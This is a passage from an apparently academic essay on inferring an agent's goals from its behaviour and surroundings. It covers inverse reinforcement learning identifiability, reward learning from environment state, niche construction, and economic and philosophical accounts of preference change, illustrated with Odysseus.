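can hold for every situation and action. If it can hold only when $x$ or $\tilde{x}$ is constant, the observations leave no way of trading present reward against future value, and the reward function is *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions fix it, here up to the constant. The observer must already know $\lambda$ and both discount factors. When the environments pass the test only narrowly, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward, as they did with the slightly weaker wind.

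A known deadline can also let an observer identify an agent's reward function from a single environment. At the last step before the deadline, only a final reward is still to come, so if the observer knows that reward, the agent's last choices show which actions it prefers for their own sake. The observer can then work out the rest of the reward function from earlier choices if the function stays the same over time, the agent can reach every situation, and its actions vary enough in where they lead. There is no such deadline when someone has settled in a place permanently.

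Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. They distinguish two reasons why a reward function stays unknown. *Representational* unidentifiability, which they regard as superficial, arises because some changes to a reward function, such as adding a constant or doubling every number, don't change the ranking. *Experimental* unidentifiability comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. An observer who can set up any environment needs only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments, where $d$ grows with the size of the problem and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. Halving the allowed error adds only a fixed number of environments. For observers with less freedom, they give a method that picks each environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it can. In a simple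 maze, it did much better than methods that use a single environment.

Even when an agent cooperates, observers still need to see it in different environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a method in which a person deliberately helps a machine learn the person's reward function, and notes that the reward function remains ambiguous if both stay in one environment.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for a method that estimates an agent's policy from a limited record, then reconstructs a reward function from that policy. More than one reward function can fit, so the method uses a least-squares rule to choose a representative. More data brings the estimate closer to that representative, which may not be the agent's actual reward function.

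### When the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this assumption a *behavioural model*. Most models in use are simple variants of choosing the best action with occasional mistakes. People don't choose that way, and Skalse doubts any model will ever describe them without error. For instance, someone who sees Odysseus struggle at the mast and overlooks his present bias will underestimate how much he wants to live.

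Skalse works out how much ambiguity each of the most common models leaves, and gives exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from a model before it yields faulty conclusions. In a less technical essay, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he writes that inverse reinforcement learning may be a practical way to learn what people want if a roughly correct model gives a roughly correct reward function. If a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward function, he thinks researchers should probably give up on the method. How accurate the reward function must be also depends on what the observer needs it for. Someone who only wants to imitate Odysseus can use the wrong reward function if it leads to the right steering.

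### Wanting and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't also learn the behavioural model from the agent's behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

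For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to $\pi$. To prove this, we can define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So if we allow every planner, behaviour alone cannot rule out any preference. Suppose that Odysseus sails home competently. He may want to be home and be good at getting there, or he may want to stay away and always choose the worst action for that purpose. He may want nothing and steer out of habit. He may also care only about the present moment and want only to make each movement that he makes.

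More environments don't help here as they did with the ship under tow, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. A man who wants to stay away and always plans badly would act the same way in every sea as one who wants to get home and plans well. Solving the wind equations gave $u=1$, which measures how strongly something in Odysseus pushes him west. Calling it a desire to go west assumes that he tends to do what he wants.

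The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best total reward available and the reward the policy earns. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a helper follows on an agent's behalf, the helper can't rule out a reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest possible.

Preferring simpler explanations, the usual response to such results, does little to identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs them both. With a few extra steps, the program for the simplest pair that fits the policy can run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, then output that policy as a habit with no reward function behind it. The program for the explanation without goals is therefore at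 most slightly longer than the simplest one. The same reasoning covers the man who wants only to make the movements that he makes. For the man who wants to stay away, the program needs only to reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse it back.

The argument also requires the explanation most people would accept to be much more complex than these, which is a conjecture. An acceptable explanation has to include how biased the person is in each situation. For example, in one study, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as bias must include its size for each. The policy contains the prices people pay, but not which part of a price is a mistake. People in different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people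 sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. Nobody has yet found a simple rule for deriving preferences from behaviour.

This conjecture is open to challenge, because an explanation may well contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to generate it. If human behaviour comes from something like preferences and biased planning, the acceptable explanation could be the simplest, and the empty ones slightly longer because they need a few extra steps. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe, since one could always replace the usual laws and initial conditions with a blank initial state and a single law that lists everything that happens.

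The comparison with physics is a weaker objection than it seems, because an observer can use simplicity to predict what Odysseus will do without dividing him into a planner and a reward function. The shortest program for his behaviour might describe a brain with many interacting parts, none of them labelled as his preferences. The comparison also doesn't rule out the explanation that Odysseus wants to stay away and plans perversely. That explanation is almost the same length as the ordinary one, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

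Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and think people must already share many of them, since we judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Anyone who sees Odysseus keep sailing for home and concludes that he wants to get there is relying on such an assumption.

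### Inferring goals together with beliefs and limits

Given some such assumptions, an observer can try to infer a goal together with something else, such as a mistaken belief. The commuter, for example, may avoid the 8:10 because she wrongly believes it is always full. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to separate goals from mistaken beliefs using a person's choices between short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot moving about a grid.

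In their example, the person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip ends at the left edge of the grid. The other takes twice as long but brings the robot closer to the treasure. A person who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the first clip. If the observer knows that the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that the person knows it too, the observer will conclude that the person likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

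$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

where $T$ is the length of the clip, $r$ is the reward for each step, and $V$ is what the person expects to follow from the final position, rightly or wrongly. The mistake about the edge then goes into $V$, and $r$ still expresses the wish to reach the treasure.

They prove that $r$ captures the person's preferences under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents how the person ranks whole futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person judges each clip by imagining how life continues after it. The imagined continuation may be wrong, but it must work the same way after every clip, and its starting point must have no lasting effect on how often each situation comes up.

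This seems to avoid the result of Cao and colleagues, in which a change in present reward could always be offset by a change in future value, because it asks for comparisons that ordinary behaviour never provides. Odysseus could say whether he would rather steer west for a day and arrive in Ithaca, or start in Ithaca. Both clips end in the same place, so $V$ cancels and his answer shows whether he likes the day's steering. He never has that choice at sea, however long we watch him.

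An observer who can't ask such questions may still learn what an agent believes about its environment if the agent's goal is sometimes known. Suppose a helmsman keeps pointing the bow north of a harbour. He may want to land further north, or he may expect a current to carry him south. If he also points north of a marked buoy when ordered to sail to it, the second explanation becomes more likely, and the observer can allow for the expected current on later voyages. This assumes that his beliefs stay the same between tasks. If the observer can assume instead that the helmsman knows the local waters, his steering is also evidence about currents the observer has never measured. If both the goal and the belief are unknown on every voyage, the observer faces the same problem as with $u+w=2$.

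Limits on what the agent can do are harder to find, because an agent that can't take a course behaves the same as one that doesn't want to. Suppose the observer knows the helmsman's goal, has a chart, and works out that a free helmsman would take a certain channel on 60 per cent of voyages. The chance that he would avoid it on ten voyages in a row is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in ten thousand, so if he does, something probably bars the way. If a free helmsman would take it on only 5 per cent of voyages, ten voyages without it would be unremarkable. The observer can infer a barrier this way only if the goal is already known, since a helmsman who hates the channel would also stay out of it.

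### A goal or a mechanism?

The methods above assume that the system has goals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare whether a system is better explained as pursuing a goal or as simply reacting. They call a system a *device* when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by what it optimises. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they accept that any physical system can be described both ways, so they ask how well each description predicts the behaviour. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, also just reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

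Their test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, it reacts to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. As an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons and takes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$. The observer averages over all values of $\epsilon$ and all four balloons. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as

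$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the triangle's moves and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions. The table gives the negative logarithm of each, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
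| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

A difference of 6.85, as on the straight path, makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. The long detour to the blue balloon still counts as agent behaviour, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would need many lucky reactions to get there. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues had to let the agent switch goals occasionally. Without this, the agent explanation scored 92.14, and the device explanation would have been more likely. The same path can therefore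 look purposeful or mechanical depending on what the observer assumes about agents.

The comparison doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it limits the planner to one that usually picks a best move and the goals to four balloons. It also starts with an observer who knows what the system is and what its inputs and outputs are. For Odysseus and his ship, the observer would first have to decide whether the crew and rigging belong to the system.

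The formulas also show what a long routine does to the evidence. Suppose that the triangle makes the same move $n$ times in the same circumstances, and that this move is always the single best way to one of the balloons. The agent explanation gives the moves a probability of at least $1/[4(n+1)]$, and the device explanation gives them $6/[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)]$. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of at least

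$$\frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{24}$$

in favour of the agent. After ten moves the odds are at least 6.5 to 1. After a thousand they are over 40,000 to 1, but by then one more move raises this lower bound by only 0.2 per cent, because the device explanation has learned the habit and predicts the next move almost perfectly too. These odds also owe a good deal to the starting assumption that a device could have had any habit at all. If the observer had reason to expect this particular habit, perhaps because somebody had built the corridor to produce it, even a thousand moves might favour neither explanation.

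## What do long-inhabited surroundings reveal about the agent's goals?

When Odysseus gets home after twenty years away, his wife Penelope isn't sure he is her husband. She tests him by telling a servant to take his bed outside the bedroom he built. In one translation on Perseids, an online platform for classical texts, this makes him very angry. In Murray's translation, also on Perseids, he explains that no mortal could easily move the bed. He built the room around an olive tree as thick as a pillar, cut off the branches, smoothed the trunk with an adze and made it into a bedpost while it was still rooted in the ground.

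The bed is a *trace*, a lasting change that an agent's past actions leave in its environment. It is also now a fixed part of the house that anyone living there has to walk around. An observer who never saw Odysseus act can still learn from the bed. Somebody must have worked for a long time to turn an olive tree into a straight bedpost with gold and ivory inlay, and people seldom work that hard on something they don't want.

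What Odysseus wanted is less clear. He describes the work in detail but never says why he used a living tree. He may have wanted a bed that nobody could move, or the tree may have stood where he wanted a bedroom. The bed is evidence of what he wanted before he left, and in the translation on The Literature Page he admits he doesn't know whether someone has cut the trunk since. If the bed has stayed in place during his twenty years away, Penelope is partly responsible.

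### How agents build order into their surroundings

Research on planning often assumes that an agent finds and uses regularities in the world. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, pointed out that an agent that stays in one world for a long time can also create and maintain them. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already classified such stability and discussed what an agent gives up in learning and planning to get it. Hammond, Converse and Grass returned to the subject in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). According to Kirsh's summary of their idea in *The Intelligent Use of Space* (1995), agents keep restoring their environment to states they already know how to deal with, so their plans have to allow for fewer surprises. A place may therefore be orderly only because someone keeps it that way.

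In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Philip Agre and Ian Horswill define a *lifeworld* as an environment described in terms of the customary ways of acting in it. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, because the cupboards and the space under a chair matter to them differently. In another example, a driver keeps a flashlight in the car, puts it back after using it and replaces the batteries. Agre and Horswill compare its presence to a *loop invariant*, a programmer's term for a condition that stays true each time a program repeats a set of steps. The driver never has to plan for a breakdown at night. Someone who looked in the car might take the flashlight for standard equipment, although only the driver's habits keep it there.

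Agre and Horswill also wrote Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook with no plan in memory. At each step the cook picks an ingredient already in progress, looks up what to do with it next, and finds a clean tool or washes a dirty one. The cook gets everything else it needs to know from the state of the kitchen. In the original version, an egg belongs to an order if it is no longer whole. In a later version, it belongs to an order if it is on the counter or in the frying pan, because idle eggs stay in the refrigerator. A visitor who knows this convention can tell which eggs are for customers, but one who thinks the cook stores spare eggs on the counter will get it wrong.

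Kirsh studied videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things. One cook laid out slices of tomato, mushroom and red pepper in tidy rows before arranging them around the edge of an oval platter she had never used. People judge length more accurately than area or volume, so the rows helped her judge how much of each vegetable was left and avoid running out of tomato partway round. Someone who saw only the rows might think she liked straight lines.

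Kirsh distinguishes arrangements that change what people can do from arrangements that only inform them. A wedge under a door stops it from opening, while a roll of film by the front door reminds its owner to have it developed. His test is whether advice from someone who knew everything could replace the arrangement. Such advice could replace the reminder about the film, but it couldn't keep the door shut.

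This distinction matters when an observer infers preferences from where people keep things. The cook who hung her favourite pan beside the stove put what she liked within reach. Some dieters do the opposite, and keep tempting food in the pantry instead of the refrigerator so that they won't see it and snack. An observer who assumed that people always keep their favourite things close would conclude that these dieters didn't much like the food. The inference is also harder in supermarkets, where managers put displays of special offers at the ends of aisles to influence what customers buy. A customer's basket therefore partly reflects what the manager wants.

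Biologists study a similar process called *niche construction*, in which organisms change the selection pressures on themselves by altering their surroundings or moving elsewhere. Aaby and Ramsey, in *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, contrast this with the traditional view that the environment sets problems and organisms adapt to them. If animals suit the place where they live, their ancestors may have adapted to it, or the animals may have changed it to suit themselves. Some niche construction counteracts outside changes, so an environment can look stable because its inhabitants are constantly working on it. Biologists agree that organisms affect their surroundings, but many doubt that the effects are strong and lasting enough to influence evolution much.

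Niche construction also shows that an agent can build something useful without having a preference for it. A spider's web may reflect only what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, and the theory doesn't require the spider to rank one outcome above another. Some niche construction even harms the organisms that do it.

### Working backwards from a vase

A visitor comes to a house where someone has lived for 30 days and finds an unbroken vase in the hallway. If a careless resident breaks the vase with probability 0.1 each day, the chance that it survives is

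$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.042.$$

If a careful resident never breaks it, the chance of finding it whole is 1, so finding it whole multiplies the odds that the resident is careful by about 24. The factor would be about 3 after ten days and over 550 after sixty.

Here, a longer history adds evidence. Watching the commuter take the 7:40 train for ten years revealed little, because both explanations of her habit predicted the same train every morning. The two residents, however, differ slightly in what they are likely to do each day, and a broken vase stays broken. The visitor can therefore look at the vase once and get evidence about thirty days that nobody watched. But the vase can't reveal more than a full record of those days would, so the ambiguities of inferring preferences from behaviour remain.

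Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They imagine a robot arriving in a place where a woman called Alice has been acting for $T$ steps. The robot sees only the present state, $s_0$. It scores each possible reward function by how probable that function makes the present state:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

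Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases. The sum covers every sequence of situations and actions that could have led to the present. For each sequence, the formula multiplies the probability of its starting point, $p(s_{-T})$, by the probability $\pi_t$ that Alice would have taken each action if $\theta$ described her preferences, and by the probability $P$ that the world would have responded as it did. Alice's choices are slightly random, like those of the agents Cao and colleagues study. The method searches for the weights that make the present state most probable, while favouring smaller weights.

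If the vase is whole, a reward function that penalises broken vases gets a high score, because Alice would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it. AIhub, a website about AI research, explains in its account of the method that the robot learns nothing about whether she likes carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of which had an easy and a hard version. In most of them, the robot's instructions left out something Alice cared about. The robot added what it inferred about her preferences to its instructions. They compared this robot with one that followed the instructions alone, one that also avoided changing anything, and one that avoided changes that made other situations unreachable.

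| Task | Instructions alone | Avoid any change | Avoid losing options | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reach a door without breaking a vase or a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples with no instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a toy train running, as instructed | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
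| Keep a toy train running without an instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The moving train tests whether the robot can distinguish Alice's effects on her surroundings from changes that happen without her. The train runs around its track whatever she does, so its position is not evidence of what she wants, and the method gave it no weight. The robot that avoided any change immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing.

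In the apple world, the basket was empty when Alice began and held two apples when the robot arrived. The method correctly gave apples in the basket a positive weight, but it also gave a small positive weight to carrying them. In the battery world, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. The robot could hardly tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, and it concluded that she wanted both. Either preference would have led it to put the second battery in the train, so it could still do what Alice wanted.

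The last vase stood so far from Alice's route that she would have left it alone even if she didn't care about it. Its survival therefore gave no evidence about her preferences, and the robot walked over it. The intact vase in the hallway example would also give no evidence if the careless resident never used the hallway, because her chance of breaking it would be zero and the factor of 24 would become 1.

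These results show that the method can work when somebody has already told the robot which features might matter and exactly how the world behaves. Shah and colleagues call those assumptions unrealistic. They also note that the inferred reward function will very probably rank the present state highest, because the method assumes Alice reached it by pursuing what she wanted. If she hasn't finished, the robot may mistake a half-done job for her goal.

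In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to worlds with too many possible pasts to list. They trained neural networks to predict the action that led to a situation and the situation before it, so that a computer could simulate backwards from the present. The computer then simulates forwards from the imagined starting point, using its current estimate of the agent's reward function, and adjusts the estimate until the two histories match. For example, if the current estimate is that Alice wants to break the vase, she breaks it in the forward history. The backward history ends in the real room, where the vase is intact, so the computer gives broken vases a lower weight.

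They tested this on simulated bodies. From a single snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over. A single snapshot of a jump was less informative, and the program needed fifty to match the original jump fairly closely.

A much simpler method, which ignores the past and aims to keep the world similar to the snapshot, did better than simulating the past on some tasks. For example, an agent trained on the true reward for running backwards scored 13,361. Given one snapshot, the simple method averaged 12,443 over three runs, while simulating the past averaged 5,730. The order reversed when the task was to balance a pendulum, where simulating the past averaged 303 out of 1,000 and the simple method averaged 6.

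These experiments are weak evidence that the method could infer a person's preferences from their house. Each snapshot shows the agent's body in the middle of the task, including how fast its joints are moving, whereas Odysseus's bed in Ithaca doesn't show how he moved.

### What an observer has to know first

The observer can't infer anything from the apples without knowing how many were in the basket when Alice arrived. If there were already two, she picked none. When Shah and colleagues had the robot treat every possible starting state as equally likely, it became less confident that Alice wanted apples, though it still picked them.

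When the robot did not know the starting state, it also avoided the distant vase, because Alice might have started on the other side of the room and had to go around it. This was the right result, but the robot reached it partly by considering journeys that Alice had never made.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing someone leave San Francisco airport. Which flight that person took depends on whether they started from New York or Tokyo. To make training easier, the researchers' method does not use this information about the start. They warn that in some applications it could therefore infer a past identical to the present, in which the agent did nothing. Someone would make the same mistake about Odysseus if they believed that the olive tree had always been a bedpost.

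The length of residence matters as well. If the visitor to the hallway thinks the resident is equally likely to have been there for 3 days or 30, the chance that a careless resident's vase is still whole is

$$\frac{0.9^3+0.9^{30}}{2}\approx 0.39,$$

and the factor in favour of care falls from 24 to 2.6.

Shah and colleagues also tried giving the robot the wrong value of $T$. When it assumed Alice had been there for less time than she had, it became unsure what she wanted. When it assumed she had been there longer, it still correctly inferred what to avoid but became worse at inferring what to do. For instance, picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she didn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more.

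Many of the traces people leave in their surroundings are side effects that nobody wanted. A path worn across a lawn shows where people walk, though perhaps none of them wanted a path. Kirsh observes that almost every activity produces by-products, and that people keep some of them, such as the old nuts and bolts from a car repair, in case they are useful later. The state of a room can also fall short of what its owner wants. Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess reveals little about how clean he would like it to be.

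Wear also becomes less informative with time. Suppose that even a careful resident breaks the vase with probability 0.01 a day. A broken vase after 30 days raises the odds that the resident is careless by a factor of about 3.7. After 300 days, the factor is only 1.05, because the vase would almost certainly be broken whether the resident was careful or careless. An intact vase after 300 days, however, would be very strong evidence of care.

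Waves can sort the pebbles on a beach by size as neatly as a person could, so an observer who doesn't know how waves move stones may think that someone arranged them. Even an observer who understands natural processes can miss some preferences, because people also want things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that we want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it contains oxygen in spite of what we do. Their method infers preferences from the effects of human effort, so it would miss this one.

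**Earlier residents.** Niche construction theorists use the term *ecological inheritance* for the altered conditions that organisms leave to their offspring. People inherit houses in the same way. If Odysseus's son Telemachus takes over the bedroom, he may keep the bed even if he dislikes it, because removing it would mean digging up a tree. The vase raises the same problem. If an earlier tenant lived in the house for the first 27 days, the present resident has had only three days to break it, so its survival favours the hypothesis that she is careful by only 1.4 to 1. When several people live in a place at once, each also limits what the others can do. Lindner and colleagues treat the whole state as the work of a single agent, and think shared places will probably need new methods.

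**Repair and cleaning.** Someone may also remove the traces an agent leaves. Suppose a housekeeper has an even chance of replacing a broken vase each day. In the long run, even a careless resident's hallway will have an unbroken vase on about 83 per cent of days. An unbroken vase is therefore only 1.2 times as likely with a careful resident as with a careless one, however long the resident has lived there.

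In one run of Toast, the cook makes an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, then washes the pans, bowls and utensils and turns off the burners. Once the customers have eaten, the kitchen looks much as it would have if they had ordered something else. Its cleanliness shows that someone wants a clean kitchen, but the washing removed the evidence of what the cook made. Odysseus's voyage leaves even less evidence, because the sea keeps no trace of the nine days he spent steering.

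## Whose preferences are they if the surroundings formed them?

An observer may know what an agent wants without knowing how it came to want it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus sends a few men inland to find out who lives on a strange coast. The people there give them lotus, and those who taste it no longer want to bring back news or go home. Odysseus drags the weeping men back to the ships and ties them under the rowing benches. Later he spends seven years on Calypso's island and still wants to go home, but his feelings for her change. Homer says she no longer pleased him, which suggests that she once did.

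### Why the men stopped wanting to go home

The refusal of Odysseus's men to leave after eating the lotus doesn't prove that their preferences changed. They may always have preferred a life of ease to going home but never had the chance to live one, in which case only their circumstances changed. They may have gained new information by learning how good lotus tastes. Or the lotus may have changed how they rank things they already knew about.

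To tell these apart, an observer needs a choice that doesn't involve the lotus and that the men faced both before and after eating it. In Homer, that choice is whether to report to Odysseus. The men set out meaning to report, but after eating they don't want to, though they could report and then go back to the lotus. This suggests that their ranking changed, but it isn't conclusive, since a man who meant to stay might avoid a captain who would make him leave.

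In *Rational Causes*, a thesis on how social scientists use the concept of preference, Grüne asks when behaviour that contradicts an agent's supposed preferences should count as a change in them. His model separates a direct change in one preference, which has an outside cause, from the collateral changes that keep the agent's other preferences consistent with it. If the lotus directly made Odysseus's men prefer staying to leaving, they would also have to stop preferring a day of mending the sails to a day of rest.

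According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice treat an agent's underlying preferences as fixed, though new information can change what it chooses. *A model of non-informational preference change* instead describes each option by its features, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. When different features start to matter, the agent's ranking of the options can change even though it has learned nothing. The lotus-eaters might know as well as ever that their families are in Ithaca and no longer care. Odysseus admits that Calypso is more beautiful than his wife, but home still matters more to him than her beauty or her offer of immortality.

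### Fixed tastes and growing experience

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes (underlying preferences) as stable over time and similar among people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When people behave differently, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes, including implicit prices.

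Stigler and Becker's main example is a person who listens to more good music the more of it he has heard. The usual explanation is that he has acquired a taste for it. They say he wants musical appreciation, which he produces from his time and his "music capital", the skill and experience he has gained by listening. As his capital grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes him less time.

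A simplified version shows how this works. Let $t$ be his weekly hours of listening and $S$ his music capital, so that he produces $M=St$ units of appreciation. Let $a$ be the strength of his taste for music and $w$ the value to him of an hour spent on something else. Suppose he chooses $t$ to maximise

$$2a\sqrt{St}-wt.$$

The best choice is

$$t=\frac{a^2S}{w^2}.$$

If $a$, $S$ and $w$ all start at 1, he listens for one hour a week. If years of listening raise $S$ to 4, he listens for four hours, although his taste hasn't changed. The cost of a unit of appreciation, $w/S$, falls by three quarters, and he gets sixteen times as much appreciation.

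In Stigler and Becker's own version, the listener also considers the future. Listening today builds capital for later, so a young person with many years left to use it has an extra reason to listen. Stigler and Becker expect the habit to weaken in old age, when there is less time left to benefit from that capital.

Heroin works the other way in their account, because using it reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from it later. Suppose this capacity halves, so that each unit of euphoria takes twice as much heroin, and a 1 per cent rise in the cost of euphoria reduces the amount the user seeks by only about 0.5 per cent. The user then gets about 29 per cent less euphoria but takes about 41 per cent more heroin. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted because their demand responds so little to cost, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes demand unresponsive.

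On this theory, the lotus-eaters and Odysseus have the same tastes and differ only in what they have eaten. Stigler and Becker add that someone who accurately foresees the harm of heroin and takes it anyway would be worse off if others stopped him. Odysseus's men had no idea what the lotus would do, so this argument doesn't oblige him to leave them where they are.

### The same hours from a changed taste

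A change of taste would explain the listener's hours equally well. If his music capital stays at 1 and his taste $a$ doubles, he also listens for four hours. His hours and the value of his time reveal only the product $a^2S$, just as Odysseus's steering in a constant wind revealed only the sum of his desire and the wind's effect.

An independent measure of his capital would help. An observer could test how well he recognises themes or follows a fugue, or give him lessons without asking him to enjoy them. If his skill improves greatly but he listens no more than before, that is evidence against the simple capital model. But Stigler and Becker's capital includes anything in his past that makes listening more rewarding, so they could reply that the test measured the wrong skill. They accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask economists to judge it by how useful it is.

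Another test uses their claim that people look ahead. Suppose the listener learns that he will lose his hearing next year. Since he will soon have no use for more music capital, he has one less reason to listen now. If instead his taste grows with exposure and he doesn't foresee this, he has no such reason to cut back. But if he does foresee it and listens partly to cultivate his taste, he might cut back too. The test therefore shows whether he looks ahead, but not whether his capital or his taste would have grown.

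A third possibility is that he is finding out what he has always liked. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of the arts, lists this "learning by consuming" alongside the theory of consumption capital. If people are discovering fixed tastes, some should find that they dislike opera and stop going, whereas growing consumption capital should push listeners towards it. A study that follows only devoted listeners would miss this difference.

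Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change*, calls changing preferences a blind spot for economics because economists have largely ignored them, even though such changes make it harder to explain what people do and to recommend what should be done. Recommendations are especially difficult when people want little because their surroundings offer little.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster takes up this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He uses the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that shifts to fit what is available, without the person intending it to. If a government aims only to satisfy the preferences people have, it loses nothing by keeping the grapes from such a fox. Elster thinks this is a reason not to take those preferences at face value. The fable is ambiguous, though,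 because the fox may have persuaded himself of a falsehood about these grapes and still like sweet grapes as much as ever. Elster treats such rationalisation as a different process from adapting a preference.

He also separates adaptive preferences from preferences that come from learning. An adaptive preference should reverse when the options change, because the lack of options sustains it, whereas a preference based on experience of both options should survive. One example is the man who drank tea for ten years because his office kitchen had nothing else. If the office begins to stock coffee and his liking for tea fades, the liking was probably adaptive. If he drinks coffee for a year, returns to tea, and still prefers it when both are on the shelf, he has learned that he likes tea better. Moving to another place tests people's preferences in a similar way.

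Deliberate *character planning* differs from both because the person intends the change. A Stoic who can't have wealth may train himself to value a simple life. Elster thinks such a person tends to raise his opinion of what he can have, whereas the fox lowers his opinion of what he can't. An observer who sees only the final rankings may be unable to tell which process produced them, because valuing simplicity more and valuing wealth less can lead to the same order.

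The lotus-eaters don't have adaptive preferences by Elster's definition, because they stopped wanting to go home while their ships were still waiting. Odysseus had no ship or crew on Calypso's island, so home was as out of reach for him as the grapes were for the fox, but he kept wanting to go there. Surroundings can therefore change people's preferences without removing any option, and people sometimes keep wanting an option they have lost. Homer never mentions whether the men recovered once they were away from the lotus.

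One objection to Elster is that fitting one's wishes to what is possible is often sensible. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), points out that most people give up childhood ambitions, such as becoming a great opera singer, without being worse off. She thinks we need a separate account of what people are owed before we can say which adaptations are bad. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that began like the fox's are rational and worth pursuing if the person would endorse them on reflection. But the upbringing that produced a preference may also have produced the standards the person uses to reflect on it.

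Elster's reversal test is also hard to apply to someone who has only known one set of circumstances. The fox wanted the grapes first, but a woman whose family never considered educating her may never have wanted an education, which would leave no earlier wish to return. If she later went to school and came to value it, this could be a suppressed wish returning, a discovery or a new preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want in work, care and risk.

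### A robot that prefers one light

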